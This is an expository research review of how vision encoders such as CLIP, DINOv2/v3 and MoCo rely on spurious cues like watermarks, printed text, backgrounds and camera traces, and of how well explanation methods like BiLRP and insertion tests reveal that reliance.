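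Before generating any explanations, they used an insertion test to confirm whether each model relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, then counted how many it now assigned to that class. They labeled a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue. They then measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlights only the cue. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate visual similarity and above 0.75 means high similarity. The table gives the results for images with the tag.

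| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model does not | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps highlighted the tag more clearly for the models that used it, so the heatmaps were somewhat informative. On the dog images there was little difference, and with the Gradient method the tag stood out more for the model that did not use it. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

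Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. For a model that relied on a cue, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The heatmaps made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept chosen by the user.

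This is relevant to the main advantage Kauffmann and colleagues see in BiLRP, which is that it can lead a person to a cue nobody suspected. They report no user study. The cue was at least visible in the images they explained, which Adebayo and colleagues consider essential because a heatmap of an image without the tag gave people little sign that the model depended on tags.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heatmaps contain more information than these results suggest. They first criticised the similarity measures. One measure should be high for a good method, but it fell only from 1.000 to 0.965 when they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, so a high value means little by itself. They then proposed a different test. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and trained a classifier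 to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network it came from.

With Integrated Gradients, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple drawn shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on rendered three-dimensional scenes. On the scenes, it was right even for images that didn't contain the cue or belong to the cue's class, where a person could see nothing unusual. For noise, it was right about half the time, as expected.

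The two sets of results are compatible because Clark and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one number, the importance of the marked area, while Cardozo and colleagues gave a classifier the whole heatmap. But they trained that classifier on 140 networks that they already knew did or did not rely on the cue. Someone inspecting a downloaded encoder has no such examples and reads the heatmap by eye.

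### How far the objection reaches BiLRP

BiLRP multiplies LRP scores from two images, so it could have the same problem in a stronger form, though neither Clark and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested pairwise explanations. If a conspicuous mark gets twice the average score in each image, the pair of marks gets 2 · 2 = 4 times the average. This assumes the scores have matching signs, as they likely do for two copies of the same logo. Suppose the logo scores +2, −1 and +1 in three dimensions of both representations. The products are 4, 1 and 1, and nothing cancels. Two unlike patches with scores of (+2, −1, +1) and (−1, +2, +1) give −2, −2 and 1. Identical marks therefore tend to produce a bold line whatever the encoder has learned.

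However, reliance is simpler to define for a similarity score than for a classifier, because there is no class label for the mark to predict. The encoder relies on the mark, for a given pair of images, if the score would fall without it. In the earlier example with text and lungs, setting the text entry to zero in both images lowers the score from 7 to 1, exactly the 6 points that BiLRP assigns to the pair of texts. In a deep network, the drop in score can differ from the value BiLRP assigns, and one would need to know by how much.

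The settings also differ. Kauffmann and colleagues ran BiLRP on ResNet-50 encoders with the default settings of the Zennit software library. Clark and colleagues applied Zennit's LRP-αβ to much smaller networks and took LRP-ε from another library. Since the two variants disagreed when the number code changed, neither result carries over to BiLRP without a test.

The strongest evidence against a pure salience effect is that BiLRP highlighted the logo on the garbage trucks for CLIP but not for SimCLR or Barlow Twins. The logo was equally conspicuous in all three cases because the pictures were the same, so the difference must come from the encoders. This does not yet show which encoder relies on the logo. In the cat and dog experiment, heatmaps also differed between networks, but the mark scored highest in those of the clean model, which had never had a chance to learn from it. Comparing heatmaps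 alone would have picked out the wrong network. For the trucks, the insertion test shows that CLIP relies on the logo, since only CLIP's classifier lost many correct answers.

The X-ray case has no such support, because Kauffmann and colleagues did not test a second encoder or edited X-rays. White lettering on a dark film would also stand out for any network.

Salience could also explain the heatmaps of their COVID-19 classifier, where annotations counted towards "positive" on positive images and towards "negative" on negative ones. LRP divides up the classifier's output, which is above zero for a positive diagnosis and below zero for a negative one. If a bright mark receives a large share of that output, its score will usually have the same sign. Averaging the heatmaps over many images, as the researchers did, does not remove this effect.

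### The digit-matching test

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP once on a problem with a known answer. They wrote a simple program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, then trained a small neural network to give the same results. After 10,000 training steps, the network's mean squared error was about 0.001. Since the network now computed nearly the same function as the program, they reasoned that a correct explanation should connect the matching digits and nothing else.

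Each digit entered the network as a list of ten numbers. The researchers made the lists for different digits partly similar so that the task would not be too easy. A six-digit sequence therefore had 60 input numbers, and its explanation had 60 by 60 scores, one for each pair of inputs. The researchers combined these scores into a 6 by 6 table, with one entry for each pair of digits. They then measured the table's cosine similarity to the true matches, averaged over many examples. BiLRP scored higher than all three simpler methods they tried.

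One of those methods is directly relevant to the argument from salience. It multiplies the input values of the two sequences and squares the result:

R_ii' = (x_i · x'_i')²

This score depends only on the inputs, much like the raw-pixel baseline of Clark and colleagues, and it could not distinguish matching digits from others. BiLRP could, so on this task its explanations depended on what the network computed and not just on which inputs were large.

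However, the test has no conspicuous feature that the network ignores. All the digits were equally relevant to the task, and none stood out visually. The researchers could have added such a feature, for example by giving every sequence a seventh symbol with very large values that the program does not count. BiLRP would then pass only if it drew no line between the seventh symbols of the two sequences.

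The test is also limited by its choice of γ, a setting that gives extra weight to positive connections. Eberle and colleagues set γ to 0.09 here after finding that small values above zero best matched the known answers. For VGG-16, where no known answers exist, they used values from 0.5 in the early layers down to 0 in the late ones. The test therefore supports the general method, but not the settings used for the drawings of corner flags or, later, of X-rays.

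A better test would use encoders whose reliance is already known. For example, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on pictures with and without text, and the models differed greatly in their sensitivity to words. If BiLRP drew equally bold lines for printed words in both kinds of model, the argument from salience would fully apply to it. Faint lines in the models that had learned little about text would make the X-ray drawings more credible.

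### What LRP's developers have answered

LRP's developers do not appear to have replied directly to Clark and colleagues. An earlier paper from their circle, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), defends explanation methods against a different test. In that test, researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and check whether the heatmaps change. A flaw in that test would not affect the cat and dog experiment, because its networks were all properly trained.

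Clark and colleagues present their study partly as a re-examination of the horse watermark finding. They describe the original case as a coincidence of two observations, that the watermark was highlighted and that it was more common on horses. This leaves out the best evidence, which came when Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the watermark and pasted it elsewhere. Their conclusion that the model relied on the watermark would hold even if the heatmap had been worthless, although they used the heatmap to find the watermark.

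Later work has not always been as careful. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) returned to the horse watermark with a version of LRP that accounts for uncertainty in a network's weights by producing a range of scores for each pixel instead of one. In a VGG-16 network, the watermark's score was high even at the 5th percentile of its range, and the researchers took this as confirmation of a Clever Hans effect. But it shows only that the highlighting is stable, because a bright mark that stands out for any network would also stand out for many versions of the same network.

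### From a highlighted region to evidence of reliance

The most direct check is to erase the mark from both images and measure how far the similarity score drops, with an area of the same size erased elsewhere as a control. With BiLRP, a researcher can also add up the scores of all feature pairs that involve the mark and compare the total with the drop caused by erasing it. If the two differed greatly across many image pairs, the explanations would be a poor guide to that encoder.

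Removing a cue can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on it when another cue is present. If a classifier labels a picture "horse" whenever it contains either a tag or a rider, erasing the tag from a picture with a rider changes nothing, but inserting the tag into a picture of a car changes the label to "horse". Insertion can also suggest reliance where there is none, which is why the direction of the errors mattered in the truck experiment.

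An insertion test also measures how strongly a model relies on a feature, which a bold line does not. With the logo inserted, the CLIP-based classifier labelled 43 of the 350 trucks from the other seven classes as garbage trucks. On the scale of Adebayo and colleagues, its score for those 350 trucks is at most 12%, just above their limit for a normal model and far below the 85% of a spurious one. CLIP does rely on the logo, but much less than researchers usually make their test models rely on a spurious feature.

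Comparing encoders on the same images keeps the watermark equally conspicuous for each. The encoders should also receive pixel values in the same numerical encoding, since changing the encoding alone changed the results of LRP-ε. If the highlighting then differs, that is a reason to test both encoders by inserting the watermark, including the one whose explanation looks harmless.

Finally, a researcher can write down a prediction before looking at the errors. Eberle and colleagues did this when they expected layer 31 of VGG-16 to be worse than layer 17 at recognising faces. For PubMedCLIP, a researcher could predict how many false alarms will disappear when someone erases the annotations. The test would need a larger collection of X-rays, and the researcher would have to fix the size of the expected difference before running the classifier.

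## Inserted text and watermarks in newer encoders

Kauffmann and colleagues reported Clever Hans strategies in encoders from 2020 and 2021. Several groups have since added text or watermarks to images and measured how newer encoders respond. These tests do not use pairwise explanations, so the argument from salience does not apply to them.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

ImageNet's "carton" class has a flaw much like the one in its garbage truck class. Many of its training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre that names a carton factory or a contact person there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) describe the watermark as a newly discovered shortcut in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, but according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), an earlier analysis of heatmaps had already found that VGG-16 uses it.

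None of the 50 carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so they are a natural removal test. A supervised ResNet-50 recognised 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation images. Cartons might be hard to recognise even with the watermark, so Li and colleagues also ran an insertion test. They laid a translucent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, over the centre of every validation image and called the new test set ImageNet-W. With the watermark, ResNet-50 recognised 88% of the cartons, 20 more than without it. The truck experiment gave no such figure for garbage trucks.

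The inserted word differs from the text on the training images, so Li and colleagues think the networks respond to the presence of a watermark rather than its wording.

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the 19 models tested. The table shows seven of them, with changes in percentage points. ViT stands for vision transformer, and B, L and H are model sizes in increasing order.

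| Model | Training | Accuracy without mark | Change with mark | Change in average probability of "carton", all images | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1% | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | ImageNet without labels, then a linear classifier | 74.6% | −20.7 | +2.94 | +44 |
| Supervised ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 79.6% | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
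| MAE, ViT-H | ImageNet without labels, then the whole network with labels | 86.9% | −3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
| Greedy soup, ViT-B | CLIP's captioned images, then ImageNet labels | 81.0% | −6.5 | +0.35 | +16 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | Original captioned images | 76.5% | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |

MoCo v3, the closest relative of SimCLR in the table, relied on the watermark about as much as the supervised ResNet-50 did. This is surprising because a logo hardly affected the classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins in the truck experiment. The position of the mark may explain the difference. Kauffmann and colleagues suggested that random crops often cut off a logo in the corner, whereas a watermark in the centre would survive most crops. If so, these encoders do not ignore printed marks in general. Repeating the MoCo v3 test with the watermark in a corner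 would help test this explanation.

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, provides weaker evidence about self-supervised encoders. Its whole network was trained further on ImageNet labels before the test, and it could have learned about the watermark during that training.

### Why CLIP lost so little

In this test, CLIP used zero-shot classification, which means it compared each picture with the written class names and chose the best match, without training on ImageNet labels. It must therefore have learned from captioned web images to connect the watermark with cartons. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on pictures of cartons in LAION, which could explain the connection.

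The effect on CLIP was much smaller than on the supervised ResNet-50. A gain of 12 points on cartons is a net gain of only six images. For the ViT-L version trained on the original data, the average probability of "carton" on these images rose by just 1.75 points, so the six were probably borderline cases. On ImageNet as a whole, the probability of "carton" barely changed, and the watermark almost never made CLIP mistake something else for a carton.

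This differs from the truck experiment, in which CLIP's classifier labelled 43 trucks of other kinds as garbage trucks. The difference may come partly from the classifiers. Kauffmann and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled trucks, so it could learn that the logo went with one class. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found in *From What to How* that matching CLIP's representations with class names is more robust to a dataset's accidental correlations than training a linear classifier on those representations.

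Results for two other models in ImageNet-W support the same conclusion. Both are "model soups", which average the weights of several networks, and were trained on CLIP's captioned images and then on ImageNet labels. The watermark raised the average probability they assigned to "carton" by 0.32 and 0.35 points, at least ten times the increase for zero-shot CLIP. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in size. A linear classifier trained on a fixed CLIP encoder with ImageNet labels would match the truck experiment more closely.

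### Other classes and other scripts

The drop in overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the carton watermark. For the supervised ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 26.7 points while the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.56. If the share of images labeled "carton" grew by about as much as the probability, those labels would account for less than a third of the lost accuracy. The watermark covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, so it may also make some objects harder to see.

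Other classes may account for some of the remaining errors. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They inserted random seven-character strings of Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits at random positions in 998 images. They then measured how well each network's output for each class separated the images with text from those without.

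Chinese characters affected the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to them. The other scripts mostly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a sensible cue, so only the Chinese characters pointed clearly to a Clever Hans effect.

Bykov and colleagues also showed that a new classifier can avoid much of the problem by ignoring some of the encoder's features. They trained a linear classifier on Caltech-256, a different collection of photographs, using the supervised network DenseNet-161 as a fixed encoder. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to Chinese characters greatly reduced the new classifier's response to those characters, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on ordinary accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues found something similar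 when they removed a few feature maps from CLIP, but the method of Bykov and colleagues leaves the encoder intact for other users.

### Class names on cats and goldfish

A watermark that names another class is a stronger test for an encoder that can recognize text in images. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) adapted ImageNet-W to use such watermarks with three fixed encoders: a ViT-L version of CLIP and ViT-B versions of SigLIP-2 and DINOv2. SigLIP-2 learns from images and captions, as CLIP does, while DINOv2 is self-supervised.

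The researchers chose ten ImageNet classes, including cats, huskies, goldfish and churches, with 1,170 training images and 50 test images each. They trained a small classifier on each encoder's representations. During training, they also overlaid each picture with the name of its class to make the classifiers more sensitive to text. They then tested the classifiers on pictures overlaid with the name of a different class.

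| Picture | Overlaid word | CLIP | SigLIP-2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | husky | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
| Goldfish | church | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

With the text inserted, CLIP's classifier got a net 21 fewer of the 50 cats right, a far larger share than the 18 of 400 trucks it lost to the logo. But the two numbers measure different things, because the classifiers in the cat test were trained on images whose text indicated the correct class. The test therefore shows how much text can matter when it predicts the class in training. The researchers also chose pairs of picture and word that caused large losses, and the average loss over all 90 mismatched pairs of the ten classes could be much smaller.

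The result for DINOv2 is informative because the text was as useful a cue for its classifier as for the others. Either the class names were not easy to extract from DINOv2's representation, or the pictures were so easy to classify that the text had no influence. With 50 images per class, a true drop in accuracy of up to about 6% could still have gone unnoticed.

Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 is less affected because it learns from images alone, so it isn't trained to use text as a hint. The comparison can't confirm this, because the encoders also learned from different images and CLIP's network is larger.

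They then tried to remove the effect of the text from the representations. They searched for a direction along which images with and without text differ, and deleted each representation's component along it. To measure the result, they calculated

remaining loss = (A − C) / (A − B)

where A is the accuracy on clean images, B the accuracy on images with text, and C the accuracy on images with text after the removal. A value of 0 means full recovery and 1 means no improvement.

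For SigLIP-2, a support vector machine found a direction that detected the text well, with F1 scores of 0.89 for "husky" and 0.97 for "church", but deleting it left 39% and 69% of the loss. Another method, LAT, takes the main direction in the differences between each marked picture and its clean copy. This direction detected the text poorly, with F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.54, but deleting it left only 4% and 15% of the loss. Neither deletion lowered accuracy on clean images. The direction that best detects text in a representation is therefore not necessarily the one through which the text changes a classifier's answer.

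### Written words in DINOv3

Training without captions is not enough to keep an encoder from learning about text. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They found that the two largest DINOv3 models they tested represent related words in similar ways, although both learned without captions or labels.

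The researchers printed 1,481 words and names on the same 96 background photographs, none of which contained detectable text. For each printed word they made a control image with the letters scrambled into a textured patch of the same size, position and colour. They then calculated

d(w) = average over backgrounds s of [ Φ(s with word w) − Φ(s with scrambled w) ]

and subtracted the average of d over the whole vocabulary, which included 80 invented words. This left a direction for each word. Finally, they checked which words had similar directions, using cosine similarity.

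Three of their measures appear below. The first is how often a country's capital is among the ten words nearest to the country's name. The second is the share of a noun's ten nearest nouns that belong to its category, such as animals or food. The third compares words with pictures by measuring how often the right class is among the ten ImageNet classes, out of 1,000, nearest to a printed class name such as "tiger". Each class is represented by the average of its photographs.

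| Encoder | Learned from captions | Capital found | Nouns in same category | Pictured class found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | No | 60.0% | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| DINOv3-H | No | 60.0% | 26.9% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-L | No | 11.7% | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| DINOv3-B | No | 0.0% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2-G | No | 0.0% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| CLIP-B | Yes | 55.0% | 29.7% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | Yes | 18.3% | 31.8% | 63.0% |
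| Untrained network | – | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0.5% |

Similar spelling does not explain the results, since "germany" and "berlin" look quite different. Photographs of a class often contain its name, but this does not explain the link between words and pictures either. When the researchers used only class photographs without detectable text, the average cosine similarity in DINOv3-H barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.230.

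DINOv2 did no better than an untrained network on these measures, which agrees with the result for class names on cats and goldfish. Gjølbye and colleagues cite two earlier studies of DINOv2. One found that the meaning of overlaid words did not affect its predictions, and the other found that it groups images by what they show rather than by the words written on them. The evidence that DINOv2 is insensitive to word meaning is fairly consistent.

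Zaigrajew and colleagues' explanation is less secure. Captions seem to help, since Gjølbye and colleagues cite a smaller experiment with the same network design and training images in which captions strengthened the representation of text, but they are evidently not necessary. Size alone doesn't explain the structure either, because DINOv2-G and Web-DINO-1B, another self-supervised model, each have at least a billion parameters and don't show it.

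Lin and colleagues traced CLIP's sensitivity to text in images to training captions that repeat that text. This explanation doesn't apply to DINOv3, which was trained without captions on images mainly from public Instagram posts. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 could have learned about printed words from the scenes around them or from other words in the same image, but they leave the question open.

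### Representing a word and relying on it

Gjølbye and colleagues designed their method to pick up a weak signal. They subtract a control, average over 96 backgrounds and compare only directions, so the comparison does not measure the size of a word's effect. Their findings on DINOv3 therefore do not show that a printed word dominates the model's representations.

Suppose two encoders each represent a truck photograph as (10, 0), where the first number is for the truck and the second is for lettering. Printing the same word on two such photographs raises the lettering number to 0.1 in the first encoder and to 8 in the second.

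| | Representation of each photograph with the word | Similarity score without the word | Similarity score with the word | Share due to the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder | (10, 0.1) | 100 | 100.01 | 0.01% |
| Second encoder | (10, 8) | 100 | 164 | 39% |

The word moves both representations in the same direction, so a test that compares directions cannot distinguish the encoders. The word strongly affects picture comparisons only in the second encoder. A downstream classifier that uses the first encoder could still rely on the word if it gives the second number a very large weight.

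Gjølbye and colleagues similarly say that their evidence concerns representations, not the behaviour of systems built on them. They conclude that text in a picture may have an effect even when an encoder is trained without captions. SwordBench tested DINOv2 but not DINOv3, so the obvious next step is to overlay the same class names and test whether classifiers built on DINOv3-H lose accuracy.

DINOv2's results call for similar caution, because an encoder that does not represent a word's meaning can still match two copies of the word by shape. In the word experiment, even the untrained network often placed words that differ by one letter close together, because most of their pixels are the same. A logo is always printed the same way, so an encoder can match it without representing its meaning. MoCo v3's response to the carton watermark may be an example of this.

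### Text processing inside CLIP

In two studies, researchers looked for the parts of transformer versions of CLIP that process text. In one, Liu and colleagues suppressed the attention heads that process lettering, which improved object recognition on images with misleading words.

To find these heads, the researchers first trained a sparse dictionary for each head, a small network that rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. This makes each pattern more likely to represent one thing. In one head, pictures with lettering such as "Tamron" and "Tabor" triggered the same pattern.

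They then pasted text onto unlabelled images and calculated how much attention to each patch strengthened a pattern. Their text score for a pattern is

text score = T / (T + O)

where T is the average contribution of a patch with text and O is the average contribution of any other patch. If T is 0.6 and O is 0.2, the score is 0.75, while 0.5 would mean no preference for text. Averaging over a head's patterns gives a score for the head. The researchers suppressed only heads with extreme scores for their layer and left the intermediate ones alone.

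Their conditional version, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong, reduced the loss on ordinary images to nearly zero in all five versions of CLIP they tested.

Accuracy recovered when the researchers changed only these heads, which is causal evidence that much of the effect of misleading words comes from a limited part of CLIP. The 46.9% gain is the largest across all versions and benchmarks, not a typical result. The benchmarks also measure object recognition, so they do not show how much suppressing these heads changes the similarity of two pictures with the same logo.

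Dreyer and colleagues instead studied CLIP's final representation. They used a sparse autoencoder to split it into 30,000 possible components, of which at most 64 are active for any one image. They then asked how much each active component adds to the match between a picture and a text. Switching off every component in turn would take too long, so they estimated its effect as

contribution of component j ≈ a_j · (∂y / ∂a_j)

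where a_j is the component's activation and y is the similarity between picture and text. If a component has an activation of 2 and y rises by 0.03 for each unit of activation, the estimated contribution is 0.06.

They checked the estimates by deleting components in order of estimated importance and recording how far the match fell. This order scored about 17, where lower is better, and a random order scored more than 25, so the estimates did identify components that matter to the match.

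The method also gives each component a label, based on the pictures that activate it most. A component is suspicious if it contributes a lot to a match but its pictures fit none of the expected labels well. Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of unexpected components, including in larger versions of CLIP. Some respond to printed text, while others come from words with several meanings, compound nouns or accidents of the dataset. The total covers all of these, so it does not measure how much CLIP relies on text.

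They found and corrected reliance on a different cue, the background features used by a CLIP-based skin lesion classifier, which made the classifier more robust. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of how removing text processing affects ordinary accuracy, having measured a loss of at most 1%.

### Independent support for the logo finding

The best-supported part of the logo finding is that adding text to a picture can change a CLIP-based classifier's output. Zaigrajew and colleagues in Warsaw showed this for a transformer version of CLIP and for SigLIP-2, and Liu and colleagues in Virginia showed that misleading words disturb five transformer versions of CLIP. None of these tests used BiLRP. Studies by Bykov and colleagues and by Dreyer and colleagues are less independent of the Berlin study, because some of their authors belong to BIFOLD, the institute behind it.

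Less evidence supports the more specific claim that a watermark can make a classifier assign images of other objects to a class the watermark doesn't name. In the closest test, ImageNet-W, the carton watermark clearly had this effect on the supervised ResNet-50 and on the classifier built on MoCo v3, but it had almost no such effect on zero-shot CLIP. The main evidence for CLIP is therefore still the truck experiment, which used one logo, one ResNet-50 encoder and a classifier trained on a few labelled classes.

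The contrast between CLIP and self-supervised encoders holds for DINOv2 when the added text is a class name, but not for MoCo v3 with the carton watermark, and it is untested for DINOv3. Someone who replaces CLIP with a self-supervised encoder to avoid the influence of printed marks should therefore test the new encoder by inserting the marks that occur in the images, in their usual positions.

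## Backgrounds and camera traces in newer encoders

Researchers have tested newer encoders for reliance on backgrounds and on traces of cameras or image compression, mostly without pairwise explanations. Text is easy to test because a program can add a word to any picture. Backgrounds are harder because two photographs of an animal in different places usually differ in other ways too. Camera and compression traces are harder still because people can't see most of them.

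### Animals in unusual surroundings

Many animals are usually photographed against the same kind of background, just as some fish are usually photographed with anglers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP relies on those backgrounds. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the wildlife website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Their test set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with a common background for the animal and 5,926 with a less common one. CLIP had to choose each animal's name from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

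One version of CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. The table compares the original CLIP, a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, and networks trained on ImageNet labels.

| Network | Training | Common background | Less common background | Drop (points) |
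|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Original CLIP | 64.3% | 45.2% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | Original CLIP | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original CLIP | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Original CLIP | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
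| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

In the three network designs trained both ways, the CLIP version lost about 6 to 8 points more than the ImageNet version. Larger CLIP models and those trained on better-filtered data lost less, but more data alone did not reliably help.

Wang and colleagues chose the photographs in a way that favours the ImageNet networks. They kept an animal only if the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, then used the backgrounds where that model did best and worst. That model lost 30.2 points, more than any other they tested. They selected photographs this way because earlier test sets had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Dreyer and colleagues, who compared CLIP with linear classifiers, took some of their test cases from a catalogue of known flaws in ImageNet.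 A fair comparison would need photographs selected without using either kind of model.

The background may not be the main reason for the drop. The animal's pose can also differ between the two groups, as when a vulture has its wings spread in the sky but folded in a tree. The ImageNet networks also lost 8 to 20 points, although nobody had selected the photographs based on those networks' errors, so the second group is probably harder for almost any model. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which masks parts of each picture and measures how CLIP's output changes, attributes the errors on CounterAnimal more to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species than to background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that isolating the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two large CLIP models.

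Wang and colleagues also explain mathematically why training with captions need not protect CLIP. In their simplified model, each image has one noisy number for the animal and one for the background. They proved that if the background almost always fits the animal in training and its signal is strong enough, a linear version of CLIP will usually fail when the two conflict. With plenty of training data, its error rate on such images is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where

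κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²)² · σ² + (2μp − 1)² · s²]

Here μ is the strength of the background signal relative to an animal signal of strength 1, and p is the share of training images whose background matches the animal. The noise in the animal and background signals is σ and s, respectively. Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below κ. If μ = 2, σ = 1, s = 0.5 and p is close to 1, then κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%.

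In a test on pictures of nine kinds of object, 80% of each kind had the same background colour. CLIP models fine-tuned by matching images to captions were no more robust than ones fine-tuned as ordinary classifiers, even when the captions named the background colour.

### Removing the background from CLIP's weights

Waterbirds, an older test set, avoids the problem of the vulture's wings. Its images are cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, so a bird's pose doesn't depend on the background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Researchers report overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

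Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edited a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP and measured the effect on this task. Each attention head has a matrix W that determines what information it passes on. One can write the matrix as

W = Σ_i σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

where u_i is a direction that the head reads from, v_i is the direction that it writes to, and σ_i is the strength of the connection. The researchers described each v_i with the words whose CLIP representations best add up to it. For one direction these included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". A language model picked out the directions that concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set their strengths to zero. This needs no images and no further training.

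Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, worked with whole attention heads instead. They compared pictures of birds on the wrong background that CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads that mattered more in the wrong answers were likely to carry the background's influence, so they replaced each such head's output with its average over all the images. They also strengthened the heads that helped to identify the bird.

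| Study and encoder | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentile and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 73.5% | 82.7% | 47.9% | 70.6% |
| Yeo and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 74.6% | 49.7% | 73.3% |
| Yeo and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 72.3% | 84.1% | 44.5% | 74.6% |
| Yeo and colleagues, ViT-H/14 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 50.3% | 71.3% |

The first row is better evidence than the others that CLIP relies on backgrounds. When Gentile and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, accuracy fell slightly, to 72.0% overall and 45.1% in the worst group. In the other three rows, part of the gain comes from strengthening the bird features. When Yeo and colleagues tried each step alone, this helped more than removing the background heads.

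Yeo and colleagues then applied the heads they had found on Waterbirds to CounterAnimal. Accuracy on the less common backgrounds rose only from 54.8% to 55.2% for ViT-B/16, from 66.1% to 66.3% for ViT-L/14 and from 72.7% to 73.8% for ViT-H/14. The gains may be small because heads that distinguish land from water encode little about snow and grass, or because viewpoint and scale cause most of the errors on CounterAnimal.

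Both studies matched pictures with written class names, as CLIP's users often do. Neither measured how much a shared background adds to the similarity score between two pictures.

### What encoders record about the camera

Every digital photograph carries faint traces of how it was taken and saved. JPEG compression discards fine detail in small blocks, sharpening exaggerates edges, and lenses and sensors leave their own patterns. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in the representations of 47 encoders. These included supervised networks, self-supervised networks (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3), and networks trained on images and captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP.

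The researchers first processed ImageNet pictures using six levels of compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing. They then trained a linear classifier on each fixed encoder to identify the processing. With some CLIP-type encoders, the classifier identified each kind of processing correctly more than 80% of the time. Accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders. The resizing method, which had disrupted the anomaly detectors, was the hardest to identify for all three groups of encoders, though accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

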